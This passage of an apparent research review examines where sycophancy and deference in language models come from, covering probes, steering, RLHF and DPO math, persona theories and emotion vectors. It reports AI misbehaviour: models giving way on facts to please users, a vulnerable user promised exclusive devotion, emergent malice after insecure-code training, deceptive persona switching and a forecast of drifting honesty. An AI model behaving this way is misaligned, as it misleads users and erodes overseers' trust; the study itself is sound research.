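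They also claim that the physician's hint erases the correct answer from the model. They trained probes to read the correct letter from activations without a hint, then tested them on questions where the hint had changed Gemma's answer. After layer 28, the probes' accuracy fell from above 90% to about 5%, well below the 25% expected from guessing. But by then the model is about to give the hinted letter, so a probe that reads the coming answer would score below chance even if the correct answer had not been erased. One of their examples suggests that the knowledge survives. Asked to reason in steps, Gemma correctly works out that a diabetic patient's urine will be low in bicarbonate, then picks the physician's option, which says it will be high.

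Neither study compares a base model with the post-trained model built from it. Joswin and colleagues show that post-trained models represent something that varies with rank, but not whether the models learned it from pretraining text, such as books about hospitals, or from being trained as assistants.

### More than one way of giving way

Models don't seem to have a single direction for sycophancy, so whether it is inherited or new may differ for each direction. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, found distinct directions for sycophantic agreement, sycophantic praise and genuine agreement, and could strengthen or weaken each without affecting the others. The persona vector for Alex, who pleases everyone, probably mixes sycophantic agreement and praise, whereas Gupta and colleagues' experiments contain no praise.

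Agreement can divide further into giving way on facts and giving way on opinions, and how separate the two are depends on the model. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) compared the internal directions for each. In Gemma-3-12B, the two directions had a cosine of 0.84, and a probe trained on either kind detected the other with an AUROC of at least 0.87. In Llama-3.1-8B, the cosine was −0.11, and the probes' AUROC on the other kind was between 0.61 and 0.70.

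Wording explains some of this, since a classifier that saw only the text of Gemma's replies had an AUROC of 0.97 for facts and 0.91 for opinions, nearly as good as the probes. Gemma may simply use similar phrases whenever it gives way. Steering gives better evidence that giving way on facts differs from giving way on opinions in Llama. Steering with the opinion direction changed the rate of giving way on opinions by 59 percentage points, while steering with the fact direction changed it by only 19.

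Deference and capitulation also seem to use partly different components. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* followed a user's stated opinion through the post-trained Llama-3.1-8B. From about layer 12 onwards, a small group of attention heads moves the opinion to the last token, before the model retrieves its answer at layer 17. Switching off these heads removed most sycophantic answers and barely affected accuracy on questions where the user gave no opinion.

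Eight of the ten most influential heads were the same when the user objected to an earlier answer and named another. When the user only expressed doubt, four were the same, and several of the others appeared to suppress the original answer. An objection that names an alternative may therefore work much like an ordinary suggestion, while a bare "Are you sure?" relies more on a separate mechanism. This could help explain why Yao and colleagues' base models resisted bare objections much better than named alternatives.

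Jain and colleagues studied three motives for sycophancy by instructing Gemma 2 to agree out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict. A classifier that saw only the replies identified the instruction just 57.8% of the time, while probes on the activations identified it every time from layer 14 onwards. The probes may only have been detecting traces of the instructions in the activations. When the researchers removed the instructions and let the situation suggest the motive, a probe still identified it 96.7% of the time, though it may have relied on differences in wording between the situations. The three motives also shared a strong common direction and differed only in weaker ones.

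All these separations were found in post-trained models. A base model might have one broad direction for pleasing people that post-training divides, or it might have several from the start. Moskvoretskii and colleagues' results for another trait, evil, make the second possibility plausible. They extracted three vectors for evil from the Olmo 3 base model, one each from character descriptions, dialogues and short stories. The vectors had cosines below 0.5 with one another, yet each could make the model's text more evil, even in the other two formats.

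## Why would preference training make a model more deferential?

In the studies of capitulation, preference training made Olmo 2 and Olmo 3 give in more often and Tülu 3 less often, so an explanation has to account for both results. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, treat preference training as making highly rewarded replies more probable. On this account, whether a model becomes more deferential depends on whether replies that agree with the user earn more reward than replies that correct the user.

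### Multiplying probabilities by reward

In RLHF, the developer wants the model to earn a high reward without moving too far from the model that training started with. The starting model is usually the SFT checkpoint, not the base model. Training therefore maximises

average reward − (1/β) KL(π ‖ π_start)

Here π is the model in training. The KL divergence measures how far π has moved from the starting model, π_start. It is the average of ln(π / π_start) over π's own replies, and is zero if the two models give every reply the same probability. A larger β reduces the penalty for moving away, so the reward has more influence on training.

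Shapira and colleagues first consider the ideal case, in which training can give each reply y any probability. The best possible model is then

π*(y) = π_start(y) e^(β r(y)) / Z

where r(y) is the reward and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, solve the equation for r(y) and put the result into the objective, which becomes (1/β) ln Z − (1/β) KL(π ‖ π*). The first term is fixed, and the second is highest when π equals π*.

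Now suppose a user states a false belief. The starting model agrees with probability p and otherwise corrects the user, and every agreeing reply earns one unit more than every correction. After training, the probability of agreeing is

p e^β / (p e^β + 1 − p)

If p is 30% and β is 1, this is 0.815 / (0.815 + 0.7), or about 54%. If β is 2, it is 76%.

| Agreement before training | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
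| 1% | 2.7% | 6.9% |
| 10% | 23% | 45% |
| 30% | 54% | 76% |
| 95% | 98% | 99% |

In each row, training adds β to the log-odds of agreeing, so the percentage changes little if the starting model almost never or almost always agrees.

Real rewards also vary among the agreeing replies and among the corrections. If β is small, agreement rises whenever agreeing replies get a higher average reward. If β is larger, the change depends on the average of e^(βr) in each group, which a few replies with very high rewards can dominate. Suppose agreeing replies always get a reward of 1, while 99% of corrections get 0 and the other 1% get 5. Agreeing replies then have the higher average reward. If 30% of replies agree before training, the share rises to 39% at β = 0.5 but falls to about 1% at β = 2, because training then strongly favours the few highly rewarded corrections.

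### Do learned rewards favour agreement?

In the usual (Bradley–Terry) reward model, the difference between two replies' rewards is the log-odds that a judge prefers the first. The one-unit advantage in the example therefore means that judges choose the agreeing reply 73% of the time. If they chose it only 60% of the time, agreement would still rise from 30% to 49% at β = 2.

Agreement can win most comparisons and still receive less reward on average than correction, because the average reward depends on the log-odds of winning rather than the share of wins. If nine in ten agreeing replies beat a correction 60% of the time and the tenth wins only 1% of the time, judges choose agreement in 54% of comparisons, but its average log-odds are slightly negative, so its average reward is lower.

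Judges may prefer agreement because it seems supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues suggest that shared mistakes are a worse problem when the judge also wrote the prompt, but they did not test this.

They did test three public reward models, with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, on questions where the user suggested an answer or challenged the assistant's. For each prompt, they had a language model write 64 replies with instructions to support the user and 64 with instructions to be accurate. The supportive replies received a higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, and this share was similar for all three reward models.

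The bias is common, but these reward models favoured correction on most prompts. The researchers acknowledge that the supportive replies may also have scored higher more because of their encouraging tone than because they agreed with the user. Not every prompt contains a false belief either; in one, the user asks for the assistant's favourite colour and suggests blue.

To test whether the bias affects behaviour, the researchers used best-of-N sampling, drawing several replies from an SFT model and keeping the one with the highest reward. As the number of samples grew, agreement rose on the prompts where the reward favoured it and fell on the others. The design nearly guarantees this result, because the same reward model sorted the prompts and picked the replies. The researchers also found that a version of the SFT model trained with PPO, a standard RLHF algorithm, agreed more often overall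 than the SFT model itself. This is more direct evidence, but it comes from a single pair of models.

### Cancelling the advantage

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty λ from the reward whenever a reply endorses a false belief. To stop agreement from rising on a given prompt, the penalty must be

λ = max(0, (1/β) ln(M_agree / M_correct))

where each M is the average of e^(βr) over that kind of reply. In the 30% example, λ is 1, which cancels the advantage exactly and leaves agreement at 30%. They prove that, of all the models that agree no more than the starting model, the one this penalty produces is closest to the result of ordinary RLHF. It should therefore preserve as much as possible of what else the model learned.

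They haven't trained a model this way, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who subtracted a similar agreement score from the reward and reduced sycophancy in best-of-N selection. Full training would be harder, because it needs a detector that recognises agreement even when the user only implies a belief, and the model could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. The penalty also doesn't reduce agreement already present in the starting model, so a model that starts out agreeing 95% of the time would still do so.

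### Does reweighting change a concept or its use?

In the ideal result of preference training, any reply to which the starting model gave zero probability stays at zero, and two equally rewarded replies keep the same relative probability. This doesn't show that preference training changes only how a model uses its concepts, because the reward and the KL penalty depend only on the replies and their probabilities, not on the model's activations.

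The rotated and weakened assistants in the two-dimensional example behaved identically, although one had a changed concept and the other only used the concept differently. So if preference training had produced them, both would have had the same reward and KL penalty. Best-of-N selection can also make the replies more agreeable without changing the network's weights.

Real training changes weights that the model uses for every prompt, so a shift toward agreement may generalise from prompts where agreement received higher reward to prompts where it didn't. The formula treats each prompt separately, so it can't be used to predict how far this would go.

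### The starting model leaves a lasting mark

If preference training multiplies existing probabilities, differences between starting models should persist. With β = 1 and the same one-unit advantage, two models that agree 10% and 30% of the time would end at 23% and 54%, and the difference in their log-odds would not change.

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, found a pattern like this in polite speech. In their task, someone who baked a cake asks a speaker how it tasted. The model is told how many stars out of five the speaker would give it, and picks the speaker's reply from eight options. People who want to be both honest and kind tend to call a one-star cake "not amazing".

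The researchers fitted a model from cognitive science to these choices. It assumes that the probability of a remark is proportional to e^(αU), where α measures how consistently the speaker picks the best remark and

U = ω_inf U_inf + ω_soc U_soc + ω_pre U_pre

The three utilities measure how accurately the remark conveys the speaker's opinion, how good it makes the listener feel, and how well it conveys the balance of honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to project. The parameter φ describes that balance, from 0 for pure kindness to 1 for pure information. The equation has the same exponential form as the ideal result of RLHF, but here the researchers infer what the speaker values from the choices.

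They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each of two preference datasets, using either DPO or PPO, for eight combinations in all. UltraFeedback emphasises following instructions and truthfulness, while Anthropic's HH-RLHF emphasises helpfulness and harmlessness. The largest changes came in the first quarter of preference training. UltraFeedback led to more weight on information and HH-RLHF to more weight on kindness, but neither made the two models converge. Qwen still put more weight than Llama on information and less on the impression it gave. The choice between DPO and PPO mattered less, except for φ, which ended near 0.7 in all the PPO runs and close to 1 for Qwen under DPO.

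Murthy and colleagues attribute the lasting difference to the base models and their pretraining data. But Alibaba and Meta had already post-trained the two starting models into assistants, and that post-training could equally explain the difference. All eight runs also began with SFT on the preferred replies, and the researchers tracked only the preference stage that followed.

These weights describe a model's choices, not its activations, and a prompt alone can easily change them. In *Using Cognitive Models to Reveal Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, Murthy and Qian (2025) report that commercial assistants told to make someone feel good gave much less weight to information and more to the impression they made. A large shift in these weights during training is therefore weak evidence that any concept changed.

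### Preference data without overt agreement

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* found a rise in capitulation that is hard to attribute to biased judges. Blank and colleagues asked Olmo 3 7B 1,000 exam questions that it answered correctly, then objected in 11 ways, such as asking "Are you sure?", without naming another answer. The model gave up its answer 12.5% of the time after SFT, 31.6% after DPO and 33.0% after the final stage.

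For about half of the DPO pairs, the developers took the preferred reply from a large model, Qwen3-32B, and the rejected one from a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, without using a judge. They assumed that the larger model writes better. Blank and colleagues repeated DPO from the SFT checkpoint with different pairs of models writing the replies.

| Preferred replies from | Rejected replies from | How often each gives way | Olmo 3 after DPO |
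|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-0.6B | 13.6% / 0.6% | 38.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-32B | 0.6% / 13.6% | 0.6% |
| Olmo 2 7B | Olmo 2 32B | 46.4% / 27.1% | 17.9% |
| Olmo 2 32B | Olmo 2 7B | 27.1% / 46.4% | 11.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.2-1B | 26.3% / 24.2% | 21.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-4B | 5.3% / 6.7% | 24.5% |

In the first row, Olmo gave way nearly three times as often as the model whose replies it had learned to prefer. Imitation alone would not explain this, but reweighting replies by a reward can. DPO has the same optimum in theory as RLHF, and with pairs like these the implied reward is the log of the ratio between a reply's probability under the large model and its probability under the small one. This rewards anything the large model does more often than the small one, including giving way.

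Across 15 such pairs, the log of the ratio between the two models' rates accounted for 76% of the variation in how often Olmo gave way. The last two rows of the table fit less well. The two Llama models gave way almost equally often, and Qwen3-14B slightly less often than Qwen3-4B, yet Olmo's rate rose well above 12.5% in both cases. Other differences between larger and smaller models probably matter too.

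The researchers then checked whether the original preference data rewarded agreement, as Shapira and colleagues' account would suggest. A language model classified 5.9% of preferred replies and 6.4% of rejected ones as endorsing the user's position. When only one reply in a pair endorsed a false belief, that reply was preferred 10.6% of the time. These comparisons suggest that DPO should have made the model less willing to agree with false beliefs.

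This is evidence against biased judgements as the cause in Olmo 3, but not against the reweighting formula. The pairs may have rewarded some broader quality of the larger model's writing that accompanies deference. Yang and colleagues found a hint of what that quality could be. They computed a sycophancy direction in each of their three models, and preferred replies lay further along it than rejected ones. The datasets that scored highest on this direction contained many words such as *pleased* and *glad*, so it may partly measure a warm tone. The judge in the other study was told not to count warmth as agreement.

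Yang and colleagues also argue that SFT contributes more to sycophancy than preference training does, because the SFT data score about as high on average and contain 7 to 43 times as many examples. But average scores are a poor guide to the effect of preference training. The first two rows of the table show results of 38.1% and 0.6% for training on the same prompts and replies with the labels swapped.

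Dropping the 60,000 pairs that best matched the change in activations between SFT and DPO did not reduce capitulation, so there was no small set of bad examples to remove. In separate runs on random subsets of the Qwen pairs, the capitulation rate was 14.3% with 10,000 pairs, 27.3% with 50,000 and 31.1% with 75,000. The full DPO run had nearly the same rate as the 75,000-pair run, though it used about 260,000 pairs, more than three times as many. This is roughly in line with the early shifts in polite speech, although full runs on smaller datasets aren't the same as checkpoints within one run.

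The choice of pairs can reverse DPO's effect on capitulation. In Tülu 3, whose developers had a GPT model judge replies from many models, capitulation fell from 11.4% after SFT to 7.0% after DPO. When Blank and colleagues repeated DPO on the same prompts with replies from the two Qwen models, capitulation rose to 27.0%.

None of this shows what DPO changed inside the model. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that the sycophancy vector inherited from pretraining had less effect in Olmo 3 7B after DPO. The model still gave way more often, so DPO may have increased capitulation through some other mechanism.

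### How much was already there after SFT?

The rise from 12.5% to 31.6% applies only to objections that name no alternative answer, so it need not conflict with Yao and colleagues' finding that capitulation is already present after SFT. When the user named a wrong answer, Olmo 3 7B capitulated 97.5% of the time after SFT and 96.7% after DPO. Preference training had little room to raise that rate. The rise on the other objections was about 1.2 in log-odds, and the same increase from 97.5% would give only 99.2%.

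DPO barely raised capitulation in Olmo 3 7B in Yang and colleagues' test, which used arguments and citations, and a ceiling effect doesn't explain why. The rate rose from 60.5% to only 63.8%, whereas the same shift in log-odds would have taken it to 83%. DPO may have made the model more responsive to bare disapproval but not much more responsive to arguments. This is only one possibility, because the tests also differ in their questions and in the length of the answers.

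In all three kinds of test that Yang and colleagues ran, SFT checkpoints scored at least 92% as high on sycophancy as the checkpoints after preference training. Preference training is therefore unlikely to be the main source of sycophancy in these models, but it could still have had an indirect influence. Much of the SFT data came from commercial assistants that had been through preference training themselves, and a model can pick up their habits by imitation. When Olmo 3 was trained only to imitate the preferred replies, capitulation rose from 12.5% to 21.3%, even though very few of those replies agreed with a user about anything.

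## Where does the assistant's stance towards the user come from?

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that an assistant's stance towards its user belongs to a character. This would explain why the stance stays much the same across very different requests, which reweighting replies prompt by prompt doesn't explain. During pretraining, a network learns to simulate real people, fictional characters and machines by learning to continue text by and about them. Post-training selects one of these characters, the Assistant, and refines it. On this account, an assistant is warm or deferential because the network is predicting what a warm or deferential character would write.

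### Selecting a character

Marks and colleagues describe post-training as a kind of Bayesian updating, in which evidence changes the probabilities of competing hypotheses. The base model starts with a range of characters that the Assistant might turn out to be, such as helpful, rude or manipulative. Each training example, with a prompt x and a reply y, raises the probability of the characters who would have been likely to write y:

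P(character | x, y) ∝ P(character) × P(y | x, character)

Suppose the Assistant starts with a 20% chance of being ingratiating and an 80% chance of being frank. An ingratiating character agrees with a doubtful claim 60% of the time and a frank one 20% of the time. Each training reply that agrees with such a claim triples the odds of the ingratiating character, so three of them raise the odds from 1:4 to 27:4, a probability of 87%. The chance that the Assistant agrees with a doubtful claim on a new subject then rises from 28% to 55%.

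This could help explain why Olmo 3 gave way more often after training on preference pairs that rarely endorsed the user's position. The preferred replies may have been typical of a character who gives way, even if nothing in those replies called for giving way. But Blank and colleagues didn't test for such a character.

The full claim in *The persona selection model* allows for other kinds of change. Post-training can teach new abilities, such as the syntax for calling tools. The Assistant remains a range of possible characters, so the conversation can bring out different ones. The network can also stop simulating the character or simulate it badly.

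The persona selection model makes so many allowances that it is hard to refute. Some of its main evidence comes from assistants that were trained to write insecure code and then expressed a wish to harm people in unrelated conversations. Marks and colleagues explain this result by arguing that someone who inserts vulnerabilities into code is more likely to be malicious. In the LessWrong discussion of *The persona selection model*, a commenter objected that the opposite result would have fitted equally well, because most insecure code comes from well-meaning but poorly trained programmers. A co-author replied that the training examples contain vulnerabilities inserted for no apparent reason, which looks more like malice than ignorance. The reply is reasonable, but a correct prediction made in advance would be stronger evidence.

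### Old features in a new role

If the Assistant is one character among many, the network should represent it with the same concepts it uses for the others. Marks and colleagues give examples found with sparse autoencoders. In Claude 3 Sonnet, an "inner conflict" feature is active both when the assistant faces an ethical dilemma and in stories about people who face one. In Claude Opus 4.5, a feature for holding back one's true thoughts is active both when the assistant withholds something it knows and in stories about concealment. The example closest to deference is a sycophancy feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, which is strongly active on text in which people flatter others. Adding this feature to the activations makes the assistant flatter its user.

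These examples all come from post-trained assistants, so they show that stories and conversations share features, but not that the features existed before post-training. For evidence that they did, Marks and colleagues rely on transfer tests, in which a sparse autoencoder trained on a base model usually also reconstructs the post-trained model's activations well.

Good transfer is weaker evidence about any single concept. The reconstruction error is averaged over all tokens, so a trust feature active on one token in ten thousand could change completely and barely affect the error. An autoencoder also models only the activations, not the weights that act on them, so its features could transfer perfectly even if later layers now responded to them differently.

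The transfer is also imperfect. Marks and colleagues cite the chat-specific features that Minder and colleagues found, which made up less than 1% of the dictionary. Marks and colleagues also warn that inherited features may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would lead researchers to overcount inherited features and undercount new ones.

### Is the character the whole explanation?

Some of the complicating evidence comes from mistakes that no human-like character would make, such as answering "No" when asked whether 3 + 5 = 8 and then correcting itself. Marks and colleagues compare these to an author's failure to write a character well. Another of their results is harder to explain this way. They wrote a message in which the user flips a coin to decide which task to give the assistant: heads for calculating the odds of rolling a seven with two dice, tails for writing a script for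 poisoning a city's water supply. The text stops just before the result, while the user is still speaking. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variants, it favoured the result that led to the task it prefers, while its base model typically gave both results about the same probability.

The bias in the user's coin shows that post-training did more than select a character for the assistant's turn. It also affects how to interpret measurements of trust, because a direction extracted from the user's message in a post-trained model, as in Lasnier and colleagues' user-turn matrices, may already reflect the Assistant's preferences.

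Marks and colleagues discuss several views of how much the Assistant character explains. They would interpret an assistant that seems loyal to its user differently:

| View | What apparent loyalty would be |
|---|---|
| Operating system | A trait of the Assistant, since the network only simulates characters and has no goals of its own |
| Router | The work of a simple mechanism that picks whichever character achieves a trained goal, such as keeping the user engaged |
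| Actor | A performance by another human-like character who is playing the Assistant |
| Narrative | A real trait of the Assistant that may not last, depending on where the story is going |
| Shoggoth | A mask worn by a network with alien goals of its own |

On the router view, an assistant can behave deceptively without simulating a deceptive character. One example given for this view is a network that has learned one character whose knowledge ends in 2025 and another whose knowledge ends in 2020. The network can deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics by switching to the second character, who really doesn't know. Capitulation might work similarly. When a user asks "Are you sure?", the network could replace a confident expert with a hesitant one, without either character changing their mind under pressure.

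Marks and colleagues don't think current evidence settles which view is right. The operating system view can explain the coin flip if the Assistant's traits carry over into everything the network writes, while on the shoggoth view the network itself would have absorbed the Assistant's preferences.

A character could also persist while its concepts change. Another commenter under *The persona selection model* on LessWrong quoted *AI 2027*, a scenario about future AI development. In it, heavy reinforcement learning gradually changes what "honest" means to an assistant, until it no longer counts a convenient turn of phrase as dishonest. The assistant would still be playing an honest character by its own definition. The scenario is a forecast, but it shows why evidence that the Assistant character is stable is not also evidence that its concepts are stable.

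### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the Assistant's place among other characters. They had post-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. Five instructions for each role and 240 questions gave 1,200 replies per role. A judge model identified the replies that expressed the role, and the researchers averaged the activations over them. They also averaged the activations over replies that each model gave as itself, and then computed

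Assistant Axis = (average as itself) − (average over all the roles)

The main axis along which the roles vary points in a similar direction, with a cosine above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model. Consultants, reviewers and evaluators are near the Assistant end, and bards, ghosts and leviathans are far from it. The Assistant therefore seems to be at one end of a range of characters, close to helpful professionals.

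To find out what the axis represented before post-training, Lu and colleagues extracted it from post-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and used it to steer the base models. The base models completed openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as" 400 times each at every steering strength. When steered towards the Assistant end, more of the speakers in the completions were supportive professionals, such as therapists and consultants, and fewer had a religious or spiritual purpose. The speakers also called themselves friendly, kind or helpful more often. Gemma's speakers became less outgoing and less anxious, and Llama's became less creative and less curious.

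Lu and colleagues conclude that the Assistant mainly inherits from helpful human characters and that post-training adds other associations, such as being an AI. The first claim is well supported, since the axis changed the base models' self-descriptions in a sensible direction. The second is less certain because "My job is to" nearly always introduces a person in ordinary text, so a base model could associate the axis with AI systems and still complete the sentence as a human.

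They also ran the post-trained Gemma's role-play replies through its base version and computed the main axes along which roles varied in each model. The top three axes had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 between the two models, so the overall arrangement of characters was largely in place before post-training. The average activations for each role had cosine similarities above 0.99, but this may mean little. If the researchers compared plain averages, the high similarity could come from a component that all activations share, as with the raw activations in Jain and colleagues' study.

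### Devotion and the Assistant

An assistant can be friendly to its users without being devoted to them, and friendliness and devotion seem to lie in different places along the axis. Lu and colleagues had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns and measured where each reply fell on the axis. The assistants stayed near their usual position when helping with code or writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. The wording of the user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell.

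In one conversation, a simulated user told Qwen about a traumatic experience and gradually withdrew from other people. Qwen drifted away from the Assistant end and promised, "I will be with you forever". It also promised never to ask the user to talk to anyone else. Lu and colleagues then replayed the user's messages while limiting how far the activations could drift:

h′ = h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

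Here v is the axis with its length set to 1, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If the activation's position along v is 3 and τ is 5, the formula adds 2 units of v. It changes nothing if the position is above 5. With this limit, Qwen was still supportive but encouraged the user to connect with other people.

The exclusive devotion in this conversation appeared as the model left its usual character, so it doesn't look like a stronger form of the friendliness that post-training selects. But this is a single case with a simulated user. The limit also cut harmful replies by nearly 60% on prompts that asked the models to play harmful characters, so it may have made Qwen more cautious in general without affecting devotion in particular.

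### Affection and agreement in Claude

For their emotion study, Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions. To get a vector for each emotion, they averaged the activations over its stories, subtracted the average over all the emotions, and removed the main axes along which neutral text varies. The vectors come entirely from stories, not from conversations with users.

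The "loving" vector was nonetheless active in some over-supportive replies. One user believed that their late grandfather was communicating by flickering the lights. The vector was strongly active where Claude acknowledged the comfort this gave the user, and less active where Claude gently pointed out that brains are good at finding patterns.

Steering with the vector also changes what Claude writes. When a user claimed to paint future events, the unsteered model attributed the matches to coincidence and suggested a way to test them. With the "loving" vector added at a tenth of the activation's usual length, it called the paintings a "profound gift". With the vector subtracted, it rejected the claim more bluntly than it did without steering. Across the sycophancy test, adding "loving", "happy" or "calm" made Claude more sycophantic, and subtracting them made it less sycophantic but harsher.

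A direction learned from stories can therefore change how an assistant treats its user's beliefs, which fits the idea that the Assistant draws on the same concepts as other characters. But this result doesn't show that Claude represents affection for its user. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the vectors track whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words, whether it belongs to the user, the Assistant or someone in a story. The "happy" and "calm" vectors also increased sycophancy, so the effect may come from a pleasant tone rather than attachment.

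### Claude before and after post-training

Sofroniew and colleagues then applied the same vectors to Claude Sonnet 4.5's base model. They gave both versions neutral questions and emotionally charged prompts, including flattery, isolation and questions about being shut down. They formatted the prompts as dialogue and measured the cosine similarity between each vector and the activation at the colon after "Assistant", just before the reply.

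Averaged over all the prompts, *brooding* rose the most and *spiteful* fell the most. The emotions that concern relationships changed less:

| Emotion | Base | Post-trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brooding | −0.0136 | 0.0267 | +0.0403 |
| Empathetic | 0.0348 | 0.0495 | +0.0147 |
| Loving | 0.0276 | 0.0333 | +0.0057 |
| Docile | 0.0220 | 0.0274 | +0.0054 |
| Suspicious | −0.0223 | −0.0322 | −0.0099 |
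| Dependent | 0.0196 | 0.0078 | −0.0118 |
| Skeptical | −0.0056 | −0.0209 | −0.0154 |
| Obstinate | 0.0187 | −0.0066 | −0.0253 |
| Spiteful | −0.0055 | −0.0359 | −0.0304 |

*Empathetic* was the most active emotion in both the base and post-trained versions, followed by *sympathetic*. Anthropic acknowledges in *The persona selection model*, a short summary of the post, that it trains Claude to respond warmly, but these activations suggest that much of the warmth was there before post-training. That warmth may not have come only from human characters, because the base model already knew about assistants. When asked about being shut down, it introduced itself as an AI assistant created by Anthropic.

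Low suspicion of the user evidently doesn't prevent disagreement. *Suspicious* and *skeptical* are less active after post-training, yet Claude's replies seem less trusting. When a user who had stopped talking to most people expected Claude to approve, the base model wrote that it was honoured by the user's trust before raising a concern, while the post-trained model opened with the concern. In response to extravagant praise, the base model gave a flattered reply, while the post-trained model disagreed and called the praise uncomfortable.

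The shift depended little on the prompt. Emotions that rose on neutral questions usually rose on charged prompts too, and the correlation between the two sets of changes was 0.90, though the changes were somewhat larger on charged prompts. If post-training had added the same vector to the activation at that colon for every prompt, the correlation would have been almost perfect. Most of the shift therefore looks like a new default tone rather than a new way of responding to particular users.

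The user's message still affected the rest. The base and post-trained models' emotion patterns correlated at 0.83 on neutral questions but only 0.67 on charged ones. For the isolated user, post-training raised *listless* and *sullen* and lowered *delighted* and *smug*. For extravagant praise, it raised *brooding* and lowered *jubilant*. The changes were also larger in later layers, which Sofroniew and colleagues take as a sign that the changes reflect the tone of the reply Claude is about to write.

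A steering test on the base model partly supports the assumption that the vectors kept their meaning. The researchers asked the model to choose between pairs of activities while adding an emotion vector to some of the activities. Emotions that were more active on activities the model liked also tended to make it choose an activity more often when their vectors were added. The correlation was 0.87, compared with 0.85 in the post-trained model.

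The researchers used the choices to calculate a rating for each activity. The rating for "disagree with someone you are trying to help" rose from 1182 in the base model to 1498 after post-training, moving it from the bottom third of the list to about the middle. The rating for "pursue your own goals independent of what users ask" fell from 1259 to 744. The two models' ratings are only roughly comparable because the researchers calculated them slightly differently. They suggest that post-training strengthened Claude's preference for disagreeing with users and weakened its preference for ignoring their requests, so deference to users' opinions and obedience to their instructions can change in opposite directions.

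### Old parts with stronger connections

Sofroniew and colleagues interpret the changes in activity mainly as changes in how the network connects its concepts. As with the weakened assistant, such changes can matter a lot even if every concept keeps its meaning. For example, if post-training doubled the effect of the "loving" vector on agreement, Claude would become more sycophantic, but the table of activities would look the same. Steering the model along that vector before and after post-training would reveal the change, but they report the sycophancy test only for the post-trained model.

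*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* directly compares the base and post-trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B, looking at the connections of the attention heads that move a user's stated opinion to the point where the model answers. The base model has no chat template and no stable convention that "I" means the user and "you" means the model, so it received plain text that stated the opinion without pronouns. The post-trained model received the same wording inside its chat template. The base model already had the mechanism. Post-training amplified the parts that carry the opinion and left the parts that retrieve the answer almost unchanged.

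On this evidence, post-training mainly changed how Llama uses a mechanism it already had, giving the user's opinion more influence over the answer. Some of this increase may come from the template, which only the post-trained model received.

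## Can a concept survive while its arrangement or its effect changes?

Researchers have compared base and post-trained models more completely for emotions, truth, refusal and party politics than for trust or loyalty. Those concepts usually remained readable after post-training, but their effect on the output sometimes changed a great deal. We can only infer that trust and loyalty follow the same pattern, because nobody has run the same tests on them. Refusal may be a better guide to deference than truth is, since developers train assistants directly on when to refuse.

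### Detecting emotion and identifying it

In a study of Llama and Gemma models, Keeman distinguishes detecting that a text is emotional (*affect reception*) from identifying which emotion it conveys (*emotion categorisation*). Some test texts name the feeling, while others convey it only through a scene, such as a table laid for two with an urn beside it.

The emotional scenes were more vivid than the neutral texts, which could explain why probes detected them so well. Keeman therefore tested a probe on 24 unemotional stories with just as much detail. It gave them an average probability of 0.04 of being emotional, compared with 0.999 for the emotional scenes, so it was evidently not just detecting vivid writing.

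Categorisation of the scenes was slightly better before post-training than after it in all three pairs of models. Keeman concludes that pretraining creates the representation of emotion and post-training rearranges it. The evidence for rearrangement comes mostly from silhouette scores, which measure how tightly texts with the same label cluster. For each text,

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is its average distance from other texts with the same label, and b is its average distance from the texts of the nearest other label. The silhouette score is the average of s over all texts. It is close to 1 if the groups are compact and far apart, and close to 0 if they overlap.

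Keeman calculated it once with the emotions as labels and once with the type of text, meaning whether the text names the feeling.

| Model | Categorisation AUROC on scenes, base → post-trained | Silhouette by emotion | Silhouette by type of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.954 → 0.933 | 0.042 → 0.040 | 0.108 → 0.129 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.988 → 0.981 | 0.044 → 0.091 | 0.117 → 0.066 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.989 → 0.987 | 0.089 → 0.038 | 0.072 → 0.133 |

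In the base Llama-3-8B, texts clustered more by type than by emotion, while in the post-trained version they clustered more by emotion. Gemma-2-9B changed in the opposite direction. All the clustering scores are low. A score of 0.044 means that the nearest other emotion is typically only about 5% farther from a text than the text's own emotion, and a score of 0.091 means about 10%.

A probe can distinguish two concepts almost perfectly even when their silhouette score is low. Suppose texts about grief and texts about rage are 10 units apart along one direction, with a spread of 1. A probe that uses this direction will tell them apart almost perfectly. But differences in topic and wording might also put any two texts about 50 units apart in other directions. Two texts about grief are then about 50 units apart, and a text about grief is about 51 units from one about rage, so the silhouette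 score is only 0.02. If post-training reduced the unrelated differences from 50 units to 30, the score would rise to 0.05, although grief and rage would still be 10 units apart along the first direction.

### Was it training or the choice of layer?

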